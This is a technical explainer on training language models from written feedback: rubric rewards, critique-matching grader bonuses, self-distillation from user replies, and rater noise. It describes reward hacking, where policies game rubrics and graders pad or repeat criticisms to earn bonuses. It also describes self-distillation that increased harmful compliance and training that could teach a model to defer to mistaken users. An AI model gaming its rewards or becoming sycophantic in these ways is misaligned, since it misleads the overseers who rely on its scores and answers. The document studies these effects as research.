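It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways it might go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90% rewarded an answer for including something, while 9% rewarded it for avoiding something. After training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answer quality, judged without the rubric, did not improve in proportion.

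This is a form of over-optimisation. A policy trained on the rubric for comforting messages could learn to acknowledge the loss three times and offer coffee in every message, and the messages would get full marks even if they read like form letters. Adding more criteria for mistakes to avoid doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, removing these pitfall criteria made no difference to the final score, perhaps because the models that wrote them were poor at predicting which mistakes the policy would make.

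### Graders that choose correctly for bad reasons

Raters who comment on real answers can see the mistakes instead of having to predict them. Developers can train a grader to find the same faults rather than compress the comments into a fixed list. The usual training method ignores the comments. The grader reads two answers, writes a critique and picks one answer, and it gets a reward of 1 if its pick matches the human choice. With only two options, a random guess earns the reward half the time.

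Wang and colleagues give an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The grader picked the right answer because it was better structured, and marked both answers as factually correct, but the human rater had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

On HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people explain their choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked the right answer. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter grader trained only on verdicts. Right answers with flawed critiques were very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

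A critique counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human rater's, so a sound objection that the rater hadn't mentioned would count against the grader. The percentages therefore measure how often the grader's reasons differed from the rater's, and may overstate how often the reasoning was bad.

### Paying graders for matching reasons

The remedy is to give the grader a bonus when its reasons agree with the human ones. For each pair of answers, the process is as follows:

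1. The grader writes a critique and picks an answer.
2. A second model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the core points from the grader's critique and from the human one. A core point is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that is the only human point that counts.
3. GPT-5-mini counts the matches. Two points match only if they make the same criticism, or give the same praise, of the same answer.
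4. It calculates precision, which is the share of the grader's points that the human also made, and recall, which is the share of the human's points that the grader found. It then combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The grader's reward depends on this score and on its verdict:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Output in the wrong format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
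| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The developer sets λ, the size of the bonus, between 0 and 1.

The rater makes three points about message B: it plays down the friend's pain, dismisses his valid feelings and lacks real empathy. Suppose the grader picks A and says that B plays down the pain and uses too much slang. One of the grader's two points matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. The grader gets 1 for the verdict but no bonus. Dropping the point about slang would raise F1 to exactly 0.5, which still wouldn't earn the bonus. Replacing it with another of the rater's points would raise F1 to 0.8 and earn the bonus.

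The bonus changes what the grader learns from a correct verdict with poor reasons. Suppose the grader judges the same pair four times and is right once with good reasons, right twice with poor ones, and wrong once. If only the verdict counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all three correct attempts get an advantage of +0.25. With λ = 1, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, so training reinforces only the correct verdict with good reasons.

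Earlier versions of the bonus were easier to exploit. When it depended on recall alone, graders learned to list as many criticisms as possible. F1 discourages that by including precision, but after long training the graders started repeating the same criticism. Wang and colleagues therefore had the scoring model give an F1 of 0 to any critique that repeated itself. They also tried giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong, which lowered accuracy and led to stagnation later in training.

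The bonus is useful only if overlap is a good sign of a sound critique. To check this, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Overlap as measured by GPT-5-mini agreed with their labels in 42 cases, or 86%. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether each critique was correct, its answers matched theirs in only 24. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 45 with the overlap method and 36 without it. With a sample this small, the true accuracy of the chosen method could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%, but its advantage over asking directly is large.

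### When there is no human critique

Written critiques are expensive, and only about 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs in the main training set had one. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an auxiliary model to predict the reward from the prompt, both answers and the grader's critique. They trained it on the pairs with human critiques, minimising the squared error of its predictions.

On the remaining pairs, a wrong verdict still gets a reward of 0. A right one gets either 1 or the prediction, whichever is larger, so a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3 and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

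A simpler scheme, which gave the bonus where human critiques existed and rewarded only the verdict elsewhere, did worse than using no bonus. When the researchers trained the auxiliary model only once, its accuracy declined as the grader's critiques changed. They therefore updated it at every step, using the pairs with human critiques, before it scored the others. In a trial on HelpSteer3 with half the critiques withheld, this worked about as well as using them all.

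The final 7-billion-parameter grader averaged 63.4% on seven tests of picking the better answer. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores. Without the bonus for reasons, the same grader averaged 61.6%. Two earlier graders with the same base model but different training scored 57.6% and 59.0%. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, close to GPT-5's 74.6%.

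Writing out reasons doesn't guarantee better verdicts, though. A conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs only a number, averaged 68.7%, well above the 7-billion-parameter grader. The conventional models improved less with size than the graders did.

The bonus improved the grader by just under 2 points, but it made a larger difference when the graders were used to train a policy. On average, four language model judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus-trained grader in 52% of comparisons and the policy trained with the verdict-only grader in 39%. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the result. The graders learned the reasons given by HelpSteer3's raters, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may not suit populations with different preferences.

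### Collecting new comments during training

Raters can only comment on the faults they see. As training changes the policy, new faults appear, and a grader that has learned from old comments may miss them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way of going back to an expert for more. In its basic form, it works like this:

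1. Train the policy for 50 steps against the grader's scores.
2. Have the expert judge about 100 of the policy's new answers. If the expert's scores haven't clearly fallen, keep training.
3. If they have, over-optimisation has set in, so stop and collect the expert's comments on fresh answers.
4. Use those comments to update the grader, then continue training.

In both settings, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI alignment experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. The grader and the policy started as the same model.

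For comparison, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement the other methods achieved and how many fewer expert judgements they needed.

| Grader | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions, with no updates | 8% | 39% |
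| Given a rubric based on the expert's judgements | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert model compared its own judgements of ten answers with the grader's, then wrote a rubric of scoring instructions to bring the two closer. The first rubric helped with stories, but later updates added little. For plans, rubrics did no better than the original instructions. A weaker grader apparently can't reproduce all of an expert's judgement from a list of criteria, even a carefully written one.

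Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters by training it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. When Ye and Benton used fine-tuning, they updated the grader at fixed intervals, without waiting for over-optimisation. The first batch had to be large, because training on only a few story judgements reduced the grader's agreement with the expert.

They also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, without the critiques, using as many story judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. It was much easier to exploit than the graders trained on full critiques, and over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. The largest run with full critiques had 800 steps between updates.

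The reverse test used the experts' critiques without their scores. The grader saw the expert's critique while writing its own judgement of a story. Ye and Benton discarded any judgement that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader on the rest without showing it the critique. This recovered about 80% of the improvement, the same as training on both critiques and scores from an equal number of expert judgements. At least in this setting, a grader could learn to give useful scores from critiques without scores.

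The new comments mattered too. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from scratch, the graders from the second and third rounds could recover the full improvement, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, couldn't.

It is uncertain how well these savings would carry over to people. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 to 5 points, but several human experts might disagree much more, and about different things. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Even the smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 detailed critiques, a lot to ask of a small group of specialists.

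One way to reduce that work might be to have experts comment only on the most informative answers. Ye and Benton compared choosing answers at random with choosing those the grader scored least consistently, and with choosing those on which it disagreed most with the expert about the advantage. Neither alternative brought the grader's scores closer to the expert's than random selection did. Two sets of grading instructions written from the same answers differed more than the selection methods did on average. They tested only graders that learned from a handful of examples in their instructions, so careful selection might still help when fine-tuning on thousands.

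## Learning from feedback without a separate score

A language model that can interpret a comment can usually act on it too, so it may not need a grader to turn the comment into a score. The methods in this section give the comment to the model being trained, measure how its answer or its probabilities change, and train it to reproduce that change without the comment.

### Training on the revised answer

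*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this idea, called imitation learning from language feedback, on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important fault of each summary in their own words. A version of GPT-3 used the comment to write five revisions, then estimated how well each one addressed it. The researchers kept the revision with the best estimate and trained GPT-3 to produce it from the post alone. In the basic update rule, the chosen revision gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0.

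After training on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. The figure for the model trained on revisions rose to 50.8% when a reward model, trained on people's choices, picked the best of 64 summaries.

The comments explain only part of the improvement. Revisions written without a comment beat the original summary 59.4% of the time, those written with one 63.9%, and the best of five 69.1%. The chosen revisions fixed the fault described in the comment 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. Model size also mattered: on the simpler task of deleting named offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was exactly right 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%.

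When the revision is code, tests can check it. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. A person explained the mistake and how to fix it, and a model rewrote the function. Training only on rewrites that passed the tests raised a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate from 26% to 36%, while training on the benchmark's solutions lowered it to 22%.

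A model trained by imitation learns nothing from revisions that fail. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make revision part of reinforcement learning instead. Llama 3.1 8B attempts a task, a much larger model writes a critique, and Llama tries again. This method, RL from Text Feedback, still needs a reward for each attempt, which comes from an answer check or a language model judge. It also uses the critique in one of two ways.

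In the self-distillation variant, the policy learns to write the second attempt straight from the original prompt, with the advantage

advantage = reward of second attempt − average reward of first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four are right after a critique. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts from each second attempt's reward would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy would learn nothing from a critique that worked every time. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts instead gives 1 − 0.25 = +0.75.

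In the feedback modelling variant, the policy also learns to predict the critique by minimising −log p(critique | prompt, answer). Each word of the critique then provides a training signal, even if every attempt at the task fails.

| Test, taken without critiques | Untrained | Rewards only (GRPO) | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
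| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, and some of the gain may have come from information it had that Llama lacked. People's comments might help less.

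### Scoring the original answer in hindsight

As *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, revising an answer costs an extra generation for each example, and the policy then trains on a text that the feedback doesn't describe. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, avoids both problems by returning to the original answer. For each reply from a user, the method works like this:

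1. Take the conversation so far, x, the answer, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. Compute the probability that the policy gives each token of y when it has only x.
3. Add o to the prompt, with a note that this is a future user message and should guide the answer. Compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Use the logarithm of the ratio as the token's advantage.

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

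Here y_i is the i-th token and y_<i is all the tokens before it. If a token's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05 when the reply is added to the context, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39. If the probability doubles, the advantage is about +0.69, and if it stays the same, the advantage is 0. Unlike the reward models built from user replies, this method needs no separate step to classify each reply.

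For example, the answer "YES, water is wet" drew the complaint "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the paper, where filler words become less likely and the answer itself becomes more likely.

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
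| is | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Most of the penalty falls at the point where the answer should have stopped. The probabilities of "is" and "wet" hardly change, although the user didn't want those words either, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and few other continuations are likely after "YES, water".

The same calculation could separate the good and bad parts of message B. Adding "Less cheerful, he's really upset" to the context should make the promise that the friend will bounce back in no time much less likely, but it might not change the probability of the sympathetic opening line.

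### Two readings of the same update

The log-ratio can go straight into the basic update rule, with a separate advantage for each token:

Σ_i A_i × ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

This update is a policy gradient, like REINFORCE's. It is also a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities. Here a single model fills both roles: it is trained, without the reply in its prompt, to reproduce the probabilities it gives when the reply is included.

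To see why the two agree, look at one position in the answer. Let p(v) be the probability of next token v without the reply, and q(v) its probability with the reply. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p is from q:

KL = Σ_v p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)]

Training changes p and treats q as a fixed target. Differentiating gives

∇KL = Σ_v ∇p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)] + Σ_v ∇p(v)

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇p(v) = p(v) ∇log p(v), the step that reduces the divergence is

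−∇KL = Σ_v p(v) × log [q(v)/p(v)] × ∇log p(v)

This is the policy-gradient update averaged over every token the policy might have written next. Using only the token it wrote gives the same result on average, but with more noise. Suppose that after "YES" the policy could only write a comma or stop, and the reply raises the probability of stopping from 0.60 to 0.96. The full average includes an advantage of +0.47 for stopping. The single-token version, which Kleine Buening and colleagues use because it is simpler, includes only the comma's advantage of −2.30, which makes stopping more likely by making the comma less likely.

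### Training on real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction, corrected the model or asked for changes. About 6,000 contained no reply to the first answer. The remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, which were used to train four models.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard prompts, mostly maths and code | Creative writing |
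|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

The only clear decline was in Qwen3-4B's results on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models are worse at interpreting replies. Qwen3-4B also had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but they had tuned the learning rate on that model. The Olmo models' gains are too small for me to draw much from any one of them.

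The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the four models were learning from other models' mistakes. This makes the update only an approximation, because the derivation assumes the policy wrote the answer itself. The gains can't have come from copying those answers, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The choice of conversations also mattered. With the same number of random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

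The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, object that nobody can tell which preferences a model has learned from raw conversations, or whether those preferences will carry over to new conversations. They have the model write down guesses about the user, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and revise them as it sees more evidence. This approach beat plain self-distillation in eight of nine comparisons, mostly by a few points, again largely with simulated users.

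### Replies that have nothing to do with the answer

Many replies are unrelated new requests. In the *WildReward* sample, these made up 86% of the replies without a clear opinion, or about 70% of all replies. A method that learned from every reply would learn mostly noise.

Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this by plotting the advantages for a set of example conversations. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. When the user instead asked what 27 × 4 is, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. Some unrelated replies produced weakly positive advantages, as mild approval would, particularly on tokens the model had been unsure about.

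These are hand-picked examples, and small effects could add up over many updates. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3 14B repeatedly on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which it had initially handled safely. Simulated users praised the refusals. The share of harmful requests the model complied with on a separate test still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the fixed remark "I like Owls" replaced the praise, the share reached 73%.

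That is a harsher test than ordinary chat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the stage of training at which the models were least safe, and random harmless prompts didn't produce the effect. But the result shows that an update can be harmful even when the reply is friendly or irrelevant.

### Comments that follow the answer step by step

The log-ratio measures how strongly a token is associated with the added text, not how good the token is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, show how this can hurt training in mathematics when the added text is a correct solution. A model that already has the solution doesn't need to write "Wait" or "Maybe", so training penalises the words it would normally use to reconsider its work. Plain self-distillation did worse than GRPO on all five models they tried. Qwen3-8B averaged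 30.6% with self-distillation and 57.4% with GRPO, and reversing the sign of the token signal raised the score to 65.7%.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) changed the added text instead. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved maths problems in numbered steps. A larger model compared the small model's work with a reference solution and wrote a critique that copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, staying close to the original reasoning.

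| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Self-distillation with the step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

Training with the critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points. The critique concentrated the penalty just after the mistake. When the reference solution was provided instead, even a fully correct answer got negative advantages almost throughout, because the reference was worded differently.

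Kara and Ersoy used only 30 test problems and took each method's best result on them from several points in training, so the exact margins are unreliable. They also chose problems that the small model usually failed, where a right-or-wrong signal provides little information. That may explain why the reference solution beat GRPO here but not in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

Independent work supports this explanation. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured how much a model's probabilities shifted just after a known error, compared with the rest of the same solution. A reference solution made almost no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. A critique by GPT-5.2 that quoted the faulty sentence and explained the fault produced a shift of 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations, but the model's own critiques produced only 0.16 to 0.25.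 Finding the error takes reasoning, and computing probabilities for an existing answer gives the model no chance to reason. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly found that raw feedback alone made a model worse, and that having the model reflect on the feedback first reversed the decline.

Unlike these critiques, chatbot users' replies rarely quote the parts they liked. Kara and Ersoy found that even "This step is correct" didn't protect a correct step unless the critique repeated the step. A reply like "Less cheerful, he's really upset" might therefore lower the probability of message B's sympathetic opening line after all, just because the model would now phrase it differently.

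### Does the method maximise the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect good results. Under idealised assumptions, they argue, the method implicitly maximises the reward that the user has in mind but never states. The argument needs three assumptions:

1. The user picks reply o with a probability proportional to p(o | x) × e^r(x, y, o), where p(o | x) is how common the reply is in general and r(x, y, o) is what the user gains by sending it after answer y.
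2. The hidden reward of an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies the user might send.
3. The policy treats the reply as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

It follows from the third assumption that the log-ratio for the whole answer equals log [p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)]. Substituting the first and averaging over replies gives

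average advantage = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) is the average of e^r(x, y, o) over replies drawn from p(o | x).

Because Z depends on the answer, subtracting log Z can cancel the difference in quality between two answers, whereas only arbitrary constants cancel in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the user gains 5 more from one answer than from another, whatever reply they send. The better answer's hidden reward is 5 higher, but so is its log Z, so the advantage is the same for both.

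The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with how the method works in practice. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write "YES" and "YES, water is wet", and users complain about extra words after 2% of the short answers and 80% of the long ones. Given a complaint, a Bayesian would raise the probability that the answer was the long one from 50% to about 98%. The training update would then reinforce the answer that caused the complaint. The real method does the opposite because the prompt presents the user's reply as guidance for a better answer, not as a clue to which answer came before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their model "highly stylized" and offer it for intuition. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

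Even a method that did maximise the user's reward could make a model less accurate. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets the correct answer, Canberra, and insists that it is Sydney. If the user's reply lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.90 to 0.30, the token gets an advantage of −1.10, and training makes the correct answer less likely. If the probability stays at 0.90 despite the reply, the advantage is zero. The outcome depends on how readily the model defers to the user, and the instruction to let the reply guide the answer encourages it to defer. Other forms of human feedback can also reward agreeable answers.

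Some evidence suggests that wrong information does little damage. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave models either correct or incorrect solutions from a stronger model. On text problems, both kinds raised accuracy by 1.95 points. On problems with images, correct solutions raised it by 3.69 points and incorrect ones by 2.98. But the incorrect solutions were probably near misses with mostly sound reasoning, and the effects of the two kinds differed mainly on the final answer, which made up at most about 2% of the tokens. By contrast, when a user mistakenly replies "No, it's Sydney", the wrong answer is the whole message. After training on WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed, so mistaken users did no visible harm on average. However, Kleine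 Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

Other replies, like the request for a vegan recipe, are right only for the user who sends them, and the policy has to answer before it knows who is asking. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with the KL divergence in the other direction, from q to p, learns the average of the probabilities it would assign after seeing each possible reply. If cheese has a probability of 0.80 for nine users in ten and 0.01 for the tenth, who is vegan, the policy gives it a probability of about 0.72. With the direction used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, and the targets held fixed, the probability would be about 0.69. In both cases, the policy becomes slightly less likely to include cheese for the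 other nine users but still usually includes it for the vegan.

If a user leaves without replying, there is no o, and so no second set of probabilities and no update. The interaction drops out of the data, whereas an advantage of zero would mean that a reply had made no difference. The last answer in every conversation therefore goes unscored, even if it solved the problem.

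## Noise, bias and disagreement: what a rating measures

Every method described so far treats a rater's judgement as evidence of what that rater prefers. But judgements differ between raters, and sometimes the same rater judges differently on another day. Suppose three people score message B, the breezy one about the lost job, at 20, 45 and 70 out of 100. They may have scored it carelessly, or they may really disagree about whether cheerfulness helps. They may also share a bias that the spread of their scores doesn't reveal.

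To separate these possibilities, write a score as a sum:

score = m + b + v + e

Here m is the average considered opinion of the target population, the people whose judgements the feedback is supposed to represent. v is the difference between the rater's own values and that average, e is random error that changes each time the rater judges, and b is a systematic bias that pushes raters in the same direction for a reason that shouldn't count.

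Suppose v has a standard deviation of 20 points and e has one of 15, so their combined standard deviation is 25. With 25 randomly chosen raters, chance typically moves the average by about 5 points, and with 2,500 raters by about 0.5. If b is 8, bias raises the average by 8 points in both cases.

| Source of difference | How to test for it | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same rater judges the same answer again and changes the verdict | It averages out |
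| Systematic bias | The average moves when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording | It stays |
| Difference in values | Raters repeat their own verdicts but keep disagreeing with each other | The average gets more precise, but people still disagree |

### A test case for each

Random error shows up when people judge the same thing twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, not much more often than chance.

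Pooled judgements can be much more stable than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to choose between chatbot answers with adverts in different places, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so random error had mostly averaged out. But both halves came from the same pool of raters using the same interface, so a shared bias would appear in both, and the result could still be wrong.

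*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied differences in values by having the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline by design. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Those differences could arise just because some groups use the scale more strictly, but that wouldn't explain why the weight people gave to harm to children also varied with their politics and ethnicity.

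These effects were small. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. But traits are only a rough guide to values, since people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree.

The same ratings can be used to test for bias. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of requests that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. One pair is about finding security flaws in an app, and another is about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

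| Pair | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| App security | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Nuclear reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on both pairs of wordings. The shifts in their ratings cancelled out for the app but mostly went the same way for the reactor, where more raters would only have measured the 15-point gap more precisely. Whether that gap is a bias depends on whether the two wordings are equivalent. One researcher judged that they were, but a careful rater might disagree, because the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output.

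### Does the preference exist?

Ghafouri and colleagues use cases like these to question what training on human feedback takes for granted. They identify three premises:

1. Each person has a preference about the answer.
2. The rating task captures that preference.
3. When people disagree, combining their responses recovers the true signal.

Critics who want AI to reflect a range of values usually attack the third premise. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on the first two, because no way of combining responses can recover a preference that never existed. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but are concerned about abstract, unfamiliar or moral questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

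The first premise fails when a response is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on some issues were so weakly related that many seemed to be answering at random. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations scored by the people who had them, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

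Other preferences have some basis, but people construct them on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate, though the two rates are equivalent. One PRISM participant scored a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which the rater noticed first.

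The second premise can fail even when everyone has a firm opinion. One rater may think "helpful" means informative, another that it means emotionally supportive, and a third that it means something the user can act on. If raters are asked which message is more helpful to the friend, one who takes the word to mean "likely to cheer him up" might pick message B every time, even while agreeing that message A is more sympathetic.

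You can't tell from a single response which of these things produced it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend asking again on another day, with different wording or in a different order. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. These checks can expose non-attitudes and preferences that depend on the wording, but they miss the problem with "helpful", because a rater who always reads the word in the same way gives the same answer every time.

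In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of answers were. Their scores stayed stable when they saw a pair again in reverse order, but they agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning. Agreement was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

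If raters disagree because they have different values, developers may want to represent both views or personalise the model. If they disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, developers should fix the question, for instance by asking separately about information, support and practical use. Developers can find out which it is by interviewing raters, or by checking whether people from different groups who agree on most items still diverge on one, a method called differential item functioning.

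### What the tests on PRISM and PluriHarms measured

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. Only 65 of those 136 had exactly the same prompt and reply, so some of the others may have deserved different scores.

They then hand-sorted the 44 cases in which the model was also the same, where scores differed by an average of 35 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They decided largely by whether they thought anyone could have a preference about the content, so they classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. However, a person with a mild preference who scored carelessly would look the same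 as a person with no preference.

No rater in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so the paper uses seven pairs of similar requests to check raters' consistency. On the three pairs it treats as equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, where it treats one request as more harmful, raters scored that request as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

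Their two best-known results use a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it is

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores of the same size

A rater whose ratio is well below 1 counts as consistent. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency won't cancel out.

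But the ratio compares scores for different requests, and Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Suppose two raters score three requests about weapons and three about cooking. The strict rater gives the weapons requests 80, 90 and 100, the permissive rater gives them 10, 50 and 90, and both give every cooking request 0. Their ratios for weapons are 0.04 and 1.15. The permissive rater counts as far less consistent only because they distinguished more sharply between the weapons requests. Strict raters' scores have little room to vary near 100, the top of the scale, which keeps their ratios low, so part of the 13.2-point gap may come from how the ratio is calculated.

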